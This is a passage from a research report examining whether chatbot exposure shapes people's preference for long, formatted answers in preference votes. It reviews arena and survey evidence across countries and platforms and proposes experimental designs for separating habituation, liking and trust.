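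Much of that disagreement could be noise. The analysis covers 20 models, so a person with 59 votes has seen each model about six times. Bradley–Terry gives an extreme score to a model that lost all of its few contests, whereas Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points a vote. Both methods used the same votes, so the drop from 0.43 to 0.04 cannot come from the voters' tastes. Splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the models from each half would help show how much is noise. If the two rankings agree no better with each other than with the overall ranking, the personal rankings reflect little individual taste.

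Gârbacea and colleagues did not estimate anyone's taste for length or formatting, and the same scarcity of votes would get in the way. For n votes in even contests, the standard error of a coefficient on a standardised feature is about

2 / √n

That comes to 0.26 for 59 votes, as large as LMSYS's coefficient for length. Even for 380 votes it is 0.10. These records are too short to show which individuals like long answers.

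The 115 people's votes could still show an average change. If they cast about 6,800 votes between them, comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's votes would estimate the change in the average weight on length with a standard error of roughly 0.05. The comparison could detect a rise of 0.1 but would probably miss a rise of 0.05. Ties would make it less precise, and the votes cover too little time for a slow habit to form.

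The same work shows why such a comparison would have to account for prompts. Some of the 115 kept to a few topics while others asked about a wide range, and the group's writing styles fell into three clusters. A voter who moves from casual chat to requests for advice may vote for answers with more bold text only because bold text suits advice.

### The nearest evidence on use and taste

No published study appears to have estimated separately how much weight heavy and light chatbot users give to length or formatting. Kirk and colleagues had the data to do this for length, but they report only one estimate for all participants. When participants chose among four opening answers, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that they would choose an answer by 1.57.

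Participants could edit their 2023 statements about how AI should behave, and the researchers grouped the wishes in the old and new versions into 20 themes. Only one theme became significantly more common, a wish for guidance tailored to the individual, which rose from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Requests for detailed explanations or for a concise or formal writing style did not become significantly more common, despite the large rise in chatbot use over those two years. However, the statements may miss changes in formatting preferences, because few people would think to write down that they like bold type.

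Some studies have compared heavy and light users on preferences other than length and formatting. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined which emails people wanted help with. The preference for help with routine emails was somewhat weaker among experienced AI users (a correlation of 0.22) than among infrequent users (0.30). How often people used AI did not significantly predict how well they understood their own preferences, but how comfortable they felt with it did.

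*Beyond Average Gains* (2026), which compared a standard AI system for learning with a more visual one, also linked comfort to higher ratings. People whose earlier experiences with chatbots had been comfortable rated the standard system's information as 0.88 points more complete than people with neutral experiences did, a large difference relative to the spread of the ratings. Frequency of use was associated with scores on only two evaluations of that system. Self-selection would produce this pattern, since people who get on well with chatbots may both use them and rate them favorably. Good past experiences could also have caused the higher ratings, and a single survey cannot establish which came first.

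*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* directly studied style and personality, letting people adjust features of an answer, such as its richness and friendliness, until they liked it. All ten participants were daily users in their twenties, so the study can't compare heavy users with novices.

Chen and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment in which experience changed how people reacted to a surface feature, a delay before the chatbot's reply. The delay affected novices and experienced users differently, both in how far they felt they were dealing with a social being and in whether they intended to use the chatbot. The experiment did not examine how the text looked.

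### Frequent users recognise machine text

A recognition test offers better evidence that people learn something about chatbot style from experience. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired freelancers to sort articles into human and machine writing. Each batch had 60 articles, half from American publications and half written by a language model given the same titles and subtitles.

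The researchers first asked five people from varied backgrounds to tell machine-written articles from human ones. Four rarely or never used chatbots for writing and did little better than chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the top scorer's, and all four did well. Together, the five frequent users identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. The four infrequent users identified 56.7% and mislabeled about half of the human articles, yet they were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

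The frequent users probably learned this skill from reading chatbot text. They pointed to particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others suspected any fancy word. Someone who was just good at reading in general would not know which fancy words to suspect. Participants received no feedback during the test, so they must have had this knowledge beforehand.

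The kind of use seems to matter more than the amount. Some of the four weaker judges did use chatbots, but not for writing. If this pattern holds in a larger group, asking people how often they use chatbots is a poor way to measure their exposure to chatbot style, because someone who asks for recipes every day may pay little attention to how the answers are written.

Russell and colleagues tested whether people could identify who had written each article, not whether they liked it. A rater who spots chatbot style immediately might find it reassuring, tedious or neither. The test shows that frequent users have learned enough about the style to form an attitude towards it, but λ could still be positive, negative or zero.

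### How training can pass for exposure

People who write for a living may judge text differently whether or not they use chatbots. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers trained in leading American creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups judged pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words without knowing who had written them. In each pair, a trained writer had written one excerpt and a chatbot the other, both in the style of the same well-known author.

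When the chatbots had received only instructions and examples, trained readers strongly preferred the human prose, choosing the machine's excerpt for writing quality about 27% of the time. General readers mildly preferred the machine's, choosing it about 57% of the time. These percentages are calculated from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's, so it equals the square of the odds of choosing the machine's.

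The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. After that, trained readers chose its excerpts for quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. Fine-tuning had evidently removed something trained readers disliked in the earlier prose, and clichés were part of it. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were less likely to choose excerpts that a software detector rated as more likely to be machine-written, but general readers did not penalize them.

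Chakrabarty and colleagues divided readers by training, not by chatbot use, but a study comparing heavy and light users could pick up the same difference by accident. Suppose that 40% of light users and 10% of heavy users are trained writers, and that chatbot use has no effect on taste. Based on their figures for prompted chatbots, light users would choose the machine's prose 45% of the time and heavy users 54%. The nine-point gap would look like habituation. If trained writers were more common among heavy users, the gap would reverse and look like satiation.

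The excerpts were continuous literary prose, so they provide no evidence about headings or bullets. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favoured prose like their own.

Writing training and chatbot use also overlap in Russell and colleagues' test, where the frequent users used chatbots for editing, copywriting or creative writing. To separate the two, a study of taste would have to show the same pairs of plain and formatted answers to trained writers who avoid chatbots and to heavy users who have never studied writing.

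## Comparing countries, languages and platforms

Exposure to chatbots also varies by country and language. If people learn to like long, formatted answers from using chatbots, the preference should be weaker where chatbots arrived later or people use them less. If the preference comes from older reading habits, a country's history with chatbots should make no difference.

Even fairly strong habituation would produce only a modest gap between countries. Suppose that raters in two countries had the same average taste for bold text before chatbots, 0.20, and that every thousand formatted answers they read adds 0.05. If they have since read an average of 2,000 in one country and 500 in the other, their tastes are now 0.30 and 0.225. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would win 57.4% of the votes in the first country and 55.6% in the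 second.

Arena votes are poorly suited to finding such a gap because people who visit an arena usually know chatbots already. If half the adults in one country use chatbots and a tenth in another do, most voters in both countries will still be chatbot users. The two groups of voters may have read equally many answers, and they have probably used the same few products. Similar style coefficients in the two countries would therefore be as consistent with habituation as with an old reading heuristic.

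Different coefficients would also be hard to interpret. Schools in one country may mark pupils down for bullet points in essays. Chinese, Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters, so bold type may be more useful than in English for marking names and key terms. Voters in different countries may ask for different things, such as advice or translations. Chatbots also write some languages better than others. According to *compar:IA*, French made up only 0.16% of the text Meta used to train Llama 2. If the few models that write a language well also format heavily, voters have good reason to trust formatting in that language, even if they have seen little of it.

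### What French voters favoured

Votes in the French government's arena show that the preference for formatting extends beyond English. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 French-language votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All estimates account for which two models were competing.

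| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% * |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% * | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

An asterisk marks an estimate that could be due to chance. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with every measurement available. The formatting-only estimate in this smaller set was 20.4%, so excluding the other votes does not explain the lower figure for bold text.

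If two answers would otherwise split the votes equally, even a 19% rise in the odds gives one of them only about 54%. The preference for bold text is therefore real but small, and its size depends on what else the regression includes, especially the identities of the models. When the researchers left these out of the full regression, the estimate for bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, because models that use a lot of bold text also tend to win for other reasons.

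Variety of vocabulary is the share of distinct words in each run of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It was more strongly associated with winning than bold text was. Voters can hardly notice it without reading, so French voters were evidently not judging by layout alone. The measure could also reflect subject matter, since an answer full of technical terms repeats words less often.

The association with bold text was positive in all 14 subjects that had enough votes, but it ranged from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government. The estimates for the smaller subjects are imprecise, but an arena elsewhere could report a higher coefficient simply because its visitors ask more about politics.

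Adjusting the French ranking for the full set of style features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. These shifts alone do not show that the control removed a bias.

The researchers compared the French ranking with seven benchmarks, but the results do not settle whether French voters reward formatting for its own sake or because better answers tend to have more of it. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models, but not GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Its correlation with the French ranking was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything, and all these differences could be due to chance. Adjusting for formatting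 slightly raised the French ranking's agreement with four versions of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, two of them based on French votes, but those differences were also within the margin of error.

### The signalling hypothesis

Bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations, and the difference was larger when the regression left out length and language. Without those controls, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single question and 7.4% higher odds after two or more.

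Zilinskas and colleagues base their explanation on research into signalling. Bold text and headings show a voter at a glance how an answer is organised and what its main points are, which should help most when the voter has little other evidence about the two models. Voters have to read an answer to notice how varied its vocabulary is. Consistent with this explanation, the association between varied vocabulary and winning hardly changed between short and long conversations.

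The votes are not enough to test this explanation, because nobody assigned voters to short or long conversations. Voters who continued may be more careful readers who paid little attention to bold text from the start, or they may have been given two answers that were hard to tell apart. The number of questions also doesn't show how closely a voter read, since someone who asked only one question may have studied the answers for ten minutes before voting.

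How the researchers measured formatting could also produce part of the contrast. They counted the bold phrases in everything a model had written up to the vote, so the counts grow with every turn. If voters care about the proportion of bold text, each additional phrase will matter less in a long conversation even if their taste is the same. This is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since the estimate for lists barely fell, from 9.0% to 7.8%.

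The hypothesis predicts that if researchers randomly added or removed bold text and headings without changing the content, votes cast after one question would change more than votes cast after several. But that result would not show whether voters had learned to rely on such cues from chatbots or from school textbooks.

### Platforms that disagree

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a more international group of voters. Showdown is part of a chat application where registered users talk to a model of their choice and are occasionally asked to compare its answer with another model's. About 32% of the users live in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe, 12% in South America, 9% in Africa and 2% in Oceania.

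These users strongly favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons and lost 20%. If the rest were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. These raw win rates also reflect differences in ability between models, and a gap of 2,000 tokens is very large, about twice the length of an average Chatbot Arena answer in 2025. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth place to tenth. Scale AI does not publish its style coefficients.

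Showdown has users in many countries, but they may be too similar to one another for a good comparison of early and late adopters. Everyone who votes there already uses a chat application, nearly 65% of users write their prompts in English, and about 89% have been to college. Showdown's users in Africa and Europe may resemble each other far more than the general populations of the two continents do.

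By contrast, HUMAINE, a continuing study by the participant-recruitment company Prolific, found a slight preference for shorter answers. Paid participants from the United Kingdom and the United States choose their own topic, talk to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and then compare them on four qualities and overall (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 50,769 decisive votes collected up to June 2026, reports that an answer one standard deviation more verbose had about 4% lower odds of winning after accounting for the models' strength.

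Habituation could explain the contrast with Showdown if HUMAINE's participants, whom Prolific recruits from the general population, had read fewer chatbot answers. The study's design could explain it equally well, because its conversations are longer, with a median of six turns, and its participants are paid to judge carefully. Prolific also describes its scores for surface features as proxies produced by a language model. If the model gave high verbosity scores mainly to padded answers, the result would show that people dislike padding, and they could still like long answers that are full of information.

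Prolific also reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This figure concerns the pattern of a person's ratings, such as whether the preferred model wins on every quality or only on some, rather than their taste for length or formatting. Two groups' averages can also differ even when group membership explains this little about individuals. If country explained 1% of the variation in people's taste for bold text, the averages of two equally sized country samples would differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. Given the spread that Caoui estimated for Chatbot Arena voters, that gap would be about 0.14, which is larger than the average taste of 0.10.

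In HUMAINE, models from DeepSeek and Qwen rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the United Kingdom. Prolific describes the first group as strong on substance and the second as stronger on style, meaning tone and feel more than layout. People in both countries speak English and gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the timing of chatbots' arrival is unlikely to explain the difference. Gaps of this size can evidently arise for other reasons, so they are also to be expected between a country that adopted chatbots early and one that adopted them late.

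### The same feature in different datasets

The method of analysis also varies between these platforms. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2025) removed that difference by applying one method to seven datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each pair of answers by a few recurring differences, and used a language model to describe those differences in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, holding word count constant.

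On Chatbot Arena, markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings from several countries, writing in prose without lists lowered the predicted win rate by 48 points. In PRISM, whose raters judged answers in 2023, a single general answer without lists or steps had a 5-point advantage.

PRISM and Community Alignment offered raters different choices, which may explain why their results look like a shift towards lists as chatbots spread. The Community Alignment data came out later, in 2025, and both projects told raters to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers were so short that few people would need a list to follow them. They also came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values. These differences matter because a dataset can only reveal a preference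 for features that differ within its pairs.

Other preferences changed direction between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters and Reddit users rewarded jokes and an informal tone, while PRISM raters penalised informality. Movva and colleagues removed prompts in other languages, so all seven results concern English text. Two platforms can therefore differ greatly even when the language is the same, so a gap between a French arena and an American one need not reflect a difference between the French and the Americans.

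### Style effects by country and language

Only one of these analyses tests whether a style preference varies by country. Using the English part of Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that the preference for plain prose over an outline or a formal letter template differed between countries by more than chance could explain. They do not report in which countries raters liked templates more, or by how much. Letter-writing conventions are much older than chatbots, so the difference may come more from schooling and office work than from exposure to chatbots.

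Preferences on their more general feature, prose as opposed to lists, varied significantly by age, education and gender, but not by country. Individual raters disagreed about this feature more than any other in the dataset. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Two national samples with different proportions of graduates could therefore differ in their average preference for lists even if nationality had no influence.

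The evidence on language is more indirect. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of more than 40,000 pairs of answers, about 8,000 of them in 13 languages other than English. They used the ratings to build reward models, programs that predict human ratings and can guide a chatbot's training. Training with the English reward model made a chatbot's answers longer and added markdown, while training with the multilingual one made them slightly shorter.

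Raters working in languages other than English may have had a weaker preference for length, but the English and multilingual ratings differ in more than language. Scale AI supplied the English-language raters, and a company called Translated supplied the others. The multilingual prompts came from conversations that people had shared by April 2023, while the general English prompts came from a collection that ran to April 2024. The multilingual answers were also shorter, averaging 1,157 characters compared with 1,734 for the general English ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in length to scripts such as Chinese and Korean, which need fewer characters.

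Several organisations could publish better comparisons from data they already have. Scale AI records the length and formatting of each answer along with the voter's continent and language, but does not share its votes with outsiders. Community Alignment covers English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so researchers could fit the same regression in all five languages.

The French arena also receives prompts in other languages, so languages could be compared within one site. *compar:IA* reports 34,335 English prompts and 1,240 Danish ones as of February 2026. If half of the Danish prompts led to a decisive vote, the standard error of a style coefficient would be about 0.08, almost as large as the French coefficient for bold text, 0.10. For English it would be about 0.015, which is precise enough. But people who write in English on a French site may be foreign students or programmers,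 so the comparison could reflect differences other than language. The site has offered its interface in other languages since November 2025, and its developers plan to publish data from Denmark. That should eventually provide larger samples of people voting in their own language on the same kind of page.

### Following places as chatbots arrive

A stronger design would follow several places as chatbots spread, starting before they are common. In this staggered-adoption design, places adopt chatbots at different times, and researchers use the places that have not yet adopted them to estimate what would have happened without adoption. People in every place would judge the same content-matched pairs at the start and again as chatbots spread. Because the pairs stay the same, better models and changing questions cannot affect the result. Researchers would also compare each place with its own past,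 which cancels out lasting differences in schooling or script.

In the table's invented example, chatbots become available in one town just after the first test and in another just after the second. Each year of use increases people's preference for bold text by 0.05.

| Town | First test | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Late adopter | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

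During the first year, taste rises by 0.05 in the early town and stays level in the late one, so the comparison gives the correct effect of 0.05. During the second year, it rises by 0.05 in both towns, so a researcher who used the early town as the comparison for the late one would wrongly conclude that chatbots had no effect. The comparison group should therefore include only places that have not yet adopted chatbots, and the study needs some places that adopt late or never.

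The design assumes that tastes in the two towns would have moved in parallel without chatbots. Researchers can check this by running two or more tests before anyone adopts chatbots. The assumption fails if something else that affects tastes arrives with chatbots. For example, a town that gets fast internet gains access to both chatbots and millions of web pages with headings and bullets, and researchers using this design would attribute the effect of both to chatbots.

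The study would have to be large. Suppose chatbots raise the share of votes for the formatted version from 56% to 59%. A study comparing two places at two dates would need about 8,700 votes per place at each date to have a reasonable chance of detecting that change. If each person judges 20 pairs, that means at least 435 people per place at each date, and more in practice because one person's votes resemble each other. Two places would also be too few, because a local event in either one could be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

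If raters in different places speak different languages, the answer pairs need translating, and length should be compared as the ratio of the two answers' lengths. A gap of 200 characters is much more text in Chinese than in English, while the ratio changes less because translation lengthens or shortens both answers. Native readers should also check that the plain and formatted versions still have the same content.

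### Anchoring items

People in different places may use the voting buttons differently even when they judge identical pairs. In HUMAINE, 9.7% of comparisons by people aged 18 to 34 ended in a tie, compared with 12.5% among those aged 55 or over. Wang and colleagues found a larger contrast between English-language raters, who mostly gave firm verdicts on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better", and multilingual raters, who hedged more. They suspect that the two suppliers had trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the two groups judged different pairs.

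Anchoring items would help researchers compare groups of raters. These are pairs of answers that every rater judges and for which researchers expect the same verdict everywhere. In some pairs, the answers have the same layout but one contains an obvious error. In others, the answers are identical, which shows how readily raters declare a tie or favour the left-hand side.

Anchors matter because careless voting weakens every coefficient. The vote regression can be extended to allow for this:

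P(A wins) = σ(d_c · (q_A − q_B + γ_c · Δstyle))

Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers, γ_c is the taste for style in country c, and d_c is how consistently raters there act on the differences they see. An ordinary regression estimates only the product of d_c and γ_c, so a smaller product can come from less consistent raters as well as from a weaker taste for style. Suppose the product is 0.30 in one country and 0.20 in another. On anchor pairs with one clearly better answer, raters pick that answer 88% of the time in the first country and 79% in the second. On the regression's log-odds scale, these are about 2.0 and 1.33, so the second country's raters are two thirds as consistent. This accounts for the whole difference between 0.30 and 0.20, so the taste for style is the same in both countries.

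An anchor works only if it means the same thing everywhere. Raters in Ohio may easily spot an error about American tax law that raters in Lyon would miss. Researchers should therefore use a dozen or more anchors and discard any that is much harder in one country than the other anchors would predict. The relationships among Prolific's five ratings were nearly the same in the United Kingdom and the United States and across age groups, which gives some reassurance for similar populations. That check does not cover raters' readiness to declare a tie, which did differ by age.

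No dataset described here includes anchors of this kind. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), comes closest. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different raters' responses to the same material. To serve as anchors across languages, these items would also need matching translations and a verdict that researchers could justify in advance.

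### Whether a "before" still exists

In countries where chatbots are common, most adults have already seen chatbot answers, so researchers can no longer measure what those adults liked beforehand. Older judgments of text provide little evidence about formatting.

Researchers can probably still get a baseline from people in places with poor internet access, speakers of languages that chatbots handle badly, and children who have not started using chatbots. Most people in such places have not chosen to avoid chatbots, so their tastes are less likely to be unusual than those of the few remaining non-users in a rich city. But they may get the internet and chatbots at the same time, and children's reading changes quickly as they grow up. The test could also change people's preferences, because the first few exposures may matter most and someone who judges 20 pairs has just read 20 formatted answers.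 Giving each person only a few pairs and recruiting new people for each round would be safer.

Schools may offer a more practical version. According to *compar:IA*, more than 1.5 million students are expected to use the French arena in 2026 through PIX, a national programme for digital skills. If schools begin on different dates, researchers could compare students in schools that have started with students in schools that have not. But many of these students will already have used chatbots, and a few lessons would add little to what they have read elsewhere. The study could measure the effect of some additional exposure, but not what the students liked before they read their first chatbot answer.

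## Experiments that change what raters are exposed to

Countries and schools adopt chatbots for their own reasons, and individuals choose how much to use them. Researchers can remove this self-selection by randomly assigning the style of answer each person reads. The groups then start with the same average taste, and any wider shift in taste during the study affects them equally. If their tastes differ at the end by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what they read.

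### The trial, step by step

Researchers would recruit several hundred adults, some who use chatbots every day and some who hardly use them. Within each group, they would randomly assign half to a chat app that answers in plain paragraphs and half to one that uses headings, bold phrases and bullets. Everyone would ask about ten of their own questions a day for eight weeks, and so read about 560 answers.

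The content has to be the same in both apps, but a model told to avoid bullets might also leave out points or explain them differently. It would be safer to have the model write each answer once and a second program lay it out in the assigned style, adding only the linking words that a paragraph needs. This would also prevent participants from switching styles by asking for a list.

Before the eight weeks begin, everyone judges 20 content-matched pairs, each a plain and a formatted version of one answer. They judge 20 more the day after the eight weeks end and another 20 six weeks later. The researchers divide the 60 pairs into three sets and vary their order, so that both groups see the same pairs at each date and nobody judges a pair twice.

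The pairs should be stored texts, because chatbots change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same items to several chatbots over 30 days. The answers from Mistral's chatbot drifted further and further from its earlier ones, mostly because of a single system change mid-month.

Both versions also have to appear on screen the same way. In the French arena's streaming experiment, Chen and colleagues found that voters called the same text complete 23 percentage points less often when it appeared all at once than when it streamed.

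Comprehension and reading time need separate items because choice alone is a poor guide to either. Each person reads one randomly chosen version of an answer while the app records how long they read, then answers questions about it with the text hidden. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), 17 of 26 participants preferred AI text in the margin of a document to AI text in a chat window, but the display had no significant effect on comprehension or time. With so few participants, only a large effect would have been significant.

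The table shows an invented set of results, with the share of votes that went to the formatted version.

| Group | Before | Just after | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read formatted answers | 55% | 60% | 57% |
| Read plain answers | 55% | 54% | 55% |

Just after the trial, the groups differ by six points, which is the effect of reading one style for eight weeks instead of the other. Six weeks later, the difference is two points. According to the earlier table of predictions, a preference that fades like this is more likely to come from liking than from trust. If formatting helped comprehension equally in both groups, and no more than it did at the start, practice in using the layout could not explain the shift in choice.

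Giving light users the formatted app tests whether people acquire a taste for formatted answers, and giving heavy users the plain app tests whether they lose it.

### Why both groups need the same test

Each group could simply rate the answers in its own app, without a separate test. Suppose the formatted app scores 70 out of 100 in the first week and the plain one 62, and that the gap narrows from eight points to six by the last week. People may have tired of bullets or warmed to paragraphs, or they may have begun to ask questions for which layout matters less. The ratings combine two effects:

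difference in the apps' ratings = effect of what is on the screen now + effect of what people read before

If both groups judge the same pairs, the first effect disappears.

Google faced this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore or notice search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a three-stage solution. In the pre-period, two randomly chosen groups of users get identical search pages, to check that the groups are alike. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group gets a different page, perhaps with more ads. In the post-period, both groups get identical pages again, so any difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier.

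The researchers had first tried to use statistical models to separate the immediate effect of changing the ads from the effect of learning, and found it practically impossible. The immediate effect was often much larger, and it varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system. A small error in estimating it could therefore hide the effect of learning. The same would probably be true of a chat app whose users ask different questions every week.

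The post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it took a new random sample from a large pool of users who normally got the standard page, and showed them the altered page for that day only. Comparing them with long-term users of the altered page showed the effect of learning as it developed. In a formatting trial, researchers could pick a few people from the plain group each week, show them formatted answers for a day, and compare their ratings with those of people who had read formatted answers all along. They should pick each person only once, because even a day of formatted answers adds exposure.

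In ten such studies, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. If taste for formatting followed the same pattern and covered half the remaining distance to its new level every four weeks, an eight-week trial would capture three quarters of the eventual change. Hohnhold and colleagues could predict how users would respond to changes in the ads, but found responses to interface changes much harder to model. Formatting is closer to an interface than to an ad, so its effects may also be harder to predict.

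The common test shows the difference between the groups but not which group's taste the experiment changed. In the invented results, the formatted group's score rose by five points and the plain group's fell by one, but a general fashion for bullets could have raised both by two points. A third group that kept using its usual chatbots and took the same tests would help show how much the plain app had reduced people's taste for formatting.

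### Month-long trials of chatbot use

Researchers have already run trials long enough for people's preferences to change, but these measured outcomes other than formatting. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to talk about personal matters, about set non-personal topics, or about anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option.

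Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The table shows the share who chose AI in each group.

| Assigned conversations | First day | Last day | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Not personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

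All three groups used ChatGPT, so the trial does not compare use with non-use, and the overall rise could partly reflect news or other events that month. The differences between the groups are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the topics at random and asked everyone the same question at the end. A month of conversations about personal matters, or about anything people liked, made them more willing to choose AI for personal issues, but a month of assigned non-personal topics did not.

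Even this comparison has a weakness, because the personal group already chose AI 11 points more often than the non-personal group on the first day. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The groups may have become less alike when some people dropped out and the researchers excluded others for using the chatbot too little. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

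Their two shorter experiments show how quickly a choice can change. Participants texted for five minutes about an emotional experience with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who talked to the AI also rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. They had apparently learned that the AI was better than they thought, which is closer to learning a cue than to growing fond of something familiar. But the researchers asked about the next choice right after the conversation, when the experience was fresh.

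A trial of chatbots' personalities comes closer to the question of style. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it was warm and talked about its supposed feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

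In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Ratings of the warm models had fallen by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. The researchers call the fall habituation, as psychologists usually would, but this report calls it satiation. The rise looks more like people coming to like what is familiar. On average, participants found the warm models no more helpful than the cold ones, and this did not change significantly over the month.

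If formatting worked like warmth, formatted answers would gradually lose some of their appeal and plain ones would gain some, the opposite of a positive exposure effect. A vote after a single exchange would then overstate how much people would like formatting after a month. But warmth and layout may behave very differently, because formatting doesn't express friendliness.

Another limitation is that each participant rated only their own model, so people who had spent three weeks with a cold model may have come to judge it by a lower standard. If everyone had finished by talking to the same moderately warm model, their ratings of it would have shown whether their taste for warmth had changed.

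One outcome is close to a common test, because everyone answered the same question about whether they would seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, people with warm models scored 5.8 points higher than people with cold ones. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation each and answered a month later, and the difference was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Repetition may therefore matter, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty. People wanted more AI companionship even as they found the warm models less engaging. A formatting trial should therefore ask people how pleasant each answer is to read as well as which one they would choose.

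The moderately warm setting was the most engaging, and the warmest was less popular. People may likewise prefer a few bold phrases to none but dislike bold in every line. A trial with only plain and heavily formatted apps could miss a preference for light formatting, which a third, lightly formatted app would reveal.

### Telling trust from liking

In the basic trial, people who come to like bullets and people who come to trust them could vote the same way. Adding a second factor, whether formatting predicts correctness during training, separates the two.

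Each person must see both layouts for formatting to predict anything, so half the participants would get mostly formatted answers and the other half mostly plain ones. The questions would have checkable answers, and the app would reveal the right one after each reply. The table shows workable proportions.

| Training | Answers with formatting | Correct when formatted | Correct when plain | Correct overall |
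|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly formatted, predictive | 75% | 75% | 55% | 70% |
| Mostly formatted, not predictive | 75% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mostly plain, predictive | 25% | 85% | 65% | 70% |
| Mostly plain, not predictive | 25% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Overall accuracy is the same in every row, so no group has more reason than another to trust the app as a whole. If people come to like what they see often, the two groups that saw mostly formatted answers should choose formatting more in the final test. If people learn to treat formatting as a sign of accuracy, the two groups in which formatting predicted accuracy should choose it more.

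The two explanations also predict different effects of the proportion of formatted answers people saw. Suppose a formatted and a plain answer conflict, and exactly one is correct. Based on their training, people in the mostly formatted predictive group should favour the formatted answer at odds of about 2.5 to 1, and those in the mostly plain predictive group at about 3 to 1. A learned cue should therefore be slightly stronger among people who saw less formatting, whereas liking should be stronger among those who saw more.

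The test should also include pairs of answers that disagree about an obscure fact. Content-matched pairs alone aren't enough to detect trust in formatting, because raters who notice that both versions say the same thing don't need a cue to which is accurate. Half the raters would see one claim with formatting, and the other half would see the rival claim with it. If each claim gets more votes when it is formatted, raters are treating formatting as a sign of truth.

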